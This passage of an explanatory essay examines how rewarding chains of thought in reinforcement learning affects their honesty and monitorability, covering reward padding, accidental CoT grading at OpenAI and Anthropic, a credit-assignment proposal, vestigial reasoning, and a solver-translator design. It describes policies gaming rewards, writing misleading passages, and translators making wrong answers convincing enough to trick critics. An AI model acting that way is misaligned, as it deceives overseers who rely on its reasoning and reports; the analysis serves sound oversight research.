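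The policy could game this reward by padding its reasoning with English, although it couldn't exploit a preference for some style of prose, because a word count doesn't depend on style. Adding 100 words of English filler to the example would raise the reward to 270/300 = 0.9. The team doesn't report that this happened. The formula also doesn't measure clarity, so a muddled chain of thought entirely in English gets the full reward.

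### What graders are allowed to read

Developers also read chains of thought to find out what a model is doing, and rewarding the appearance of this reasoning can make it less informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceptive. It reports that models that think longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at current scale does not appear to reduce monitorability much. OpenAI has since added such measurements to its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks, and released data and code so that other developers can take the same measurements.

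OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported accidentally giving the reward process access to the chain of thought (CoT), which implies that they normally try to prevent it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists the incidents Anthropic has disclosed. During the training of Claude Mythos, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed a much smaller number in Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, and a miscommunication had led to exposure in Opus 4.

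Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the earlier error in Opus 4.6. The repeated error supports this criticism, but the 8% figure doesn't measure how much the rewards depended on the content of the chains of thought. If a grader received the reasoning but based its score almost entirely on the answer, the effect on the reasoning could be small.

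During some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, language-model graders saw the models' chains of thought. OpenAI investigated whether this had damaged monitorability and presented evidence that it had not. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The review is a useful outside check, though Redwood did not train its own models to test the effect.

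In DeepSeek's published method for R1, the helpfulness critic evaluated only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. But the safety critic also evaluated the reasoning, to catch harmful content there, and the language reward applied only to the reasoning.

### Sharing out credit among the thoughts

*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a proposal whose experiments are only planned, argues for letting a critic read the chain of thought. An answer check first decides whether a response earns a reward. The critic, a second model, then reads the chain of thought and works out which steps contributed to the result.

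Suppose a policy states the facts of a problem, tries an approach that fails, and then solves the problem another way. Ordinary GRPO reinforces all three parts equally. Under the proposal, the developer could reward only the first and last parts. Or the reviewer could replace the failed attempt with a sentence explaining why to skip it, and the policy would learn from the edited version.

In this proposal, a chain of thought is faithful if it includes every piece of information that could have been a decision point in the model's hidden computation. The reviewer can't see that computation, so if the written reasoning omits what mattered, the reviewer will credit the wrong steps and the policy will learn less from its success. According to the proposal, faithful reasoning will spread because it leads to better learning.

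It also claims that a policy can't gain by gaming the reviewer, because the reviewer only divides a reward of fixed size. This prevents one serious failure, since impressive reasoning can't earn a reward for a wrong answer. But the simplest version of the proposal rewards every token in a useful step and no others. If each useful token earns 1, a response with 40 of them earns 40 and a response with 80 earns 80, so the total isn't fixed. A developer would have to divide a set amount among the useful tokens to make the claim true.

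Even then, the reviewer would influence what the policy writes. If the reviewer credits a passage that sounds important but did nothing, training makes that passage more likely. The response isn't penalised for misleading the reviewer, because it receives the full reward for a right answer. Faithful reasoning would spread as predicted only if the damage from misplaced credit made the policy less likely to write misleading passages, and it might make the policy more likely to write them. Because wrong credit could harm the policy, the proposal suggests training only where several reviewers agree, but reviewers can agree on a plausible mistake.

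A related argument is that rewarded reasoning may serve no purpose. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever appears in successful responses, whether or not it helped. For example, a policy that decides on loan applications might be rewarded for approving applicants from one country. It might discuss each applicant's income at length, then approve those from that country because it has learned to react to the country when it writes its decision. The discussion of income appears in the rewarded responses, so training reinforces it too. This is called vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function.

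This argument is about what training can leave behind and doesn't establish how much of a typical chain of thought is vestigial. A developer could test a particular case by deleting the reasoning and checking whether the model's decisions change. If they don't, a reviewer who reads only the text has little chance of assigning credit correctly.

The argument also weakens the case for leaving the chain of thought ungraded, since the discussion of income could survive under a reward that depends only on the decision. Keeping critics away from the chain of thought removes one pressure that could make it misleading, but doesn't ensure that it explains the answer. A length penalty might remove some of the idle text, but it would also be a way of grading the chain of thought.

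### Separating the solution from the thinking

Much of the conflict arises because one text serves two purposes. Readers need a clear solution to check a result, such as the proofs that DeepSeekMath-V2's critic grades, while developers who want to know how the model reached that result need the reasoning that came before. In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the policy's reasoning was also the solution it presented, so any reward for clarity changed how it solved the problem. They suggested training one model to find the answer and a second to turn its reasoning into a readable solution, and thought their measurements might overstate how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility.

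Kim and Lee tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained a solver on right answers alone and then froze it. They trained a second copy of the base model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a 1.5-billion-parameter critic would rate it as convincing. As in the original game, the translator also played a sneaky role to help train the critic. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

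| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

Splitting the work between a solver and a translator removed almost all of the accuracy loss. The design nearly guarantees this, because the translator loses reward for changing the solver's answer, and it kept the answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee point out that the single model in the ordinary game also had no room to reason before it wrote its solution, so a private chain of thought might have closed part of the accuracy gap without a second model. They did not test the rewritten solutions on people, but they observed that the text became shorter and more structured.

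Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver, even if its reasoning differs. If the solver guessed a formula from a few cases and happened to be right, the translator could supply a sound derivation that the solver never used. That derivation would help readers check the answer but mislead them about how the solver found it.

The translator can also make a wrong answer look better. When the solver is wrong, the translator's reward is −2 if the critic finds its version less convincing than the average of four attempts. If the critic finds it more convincing, the reward is minus its normalised score, which with four attempts can't put the reward below about −1.7. The translator therefore always gets a higher reward for a version that is more convincing than average, even for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both roles trick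 the critic when the solver is wrong. They rely on the critic to learn to resist, which again requires an answer key.

Separating the texts is also less effective when one model writes both, as R1 does. A critic that reads only the final summary can't directly reward a style of thinking, but under basic GRPO, a high score for the summary also reinforces the thoughts that came before it. When DeepSeek trained this way for too long with its helpfulness critic, the reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell. DeepSeek did not measure whether the thoughts also became less informative. In Kim and Lee's design, the reward for readability can't change the solver's reasoning, because the solver's parameters stay fixed.
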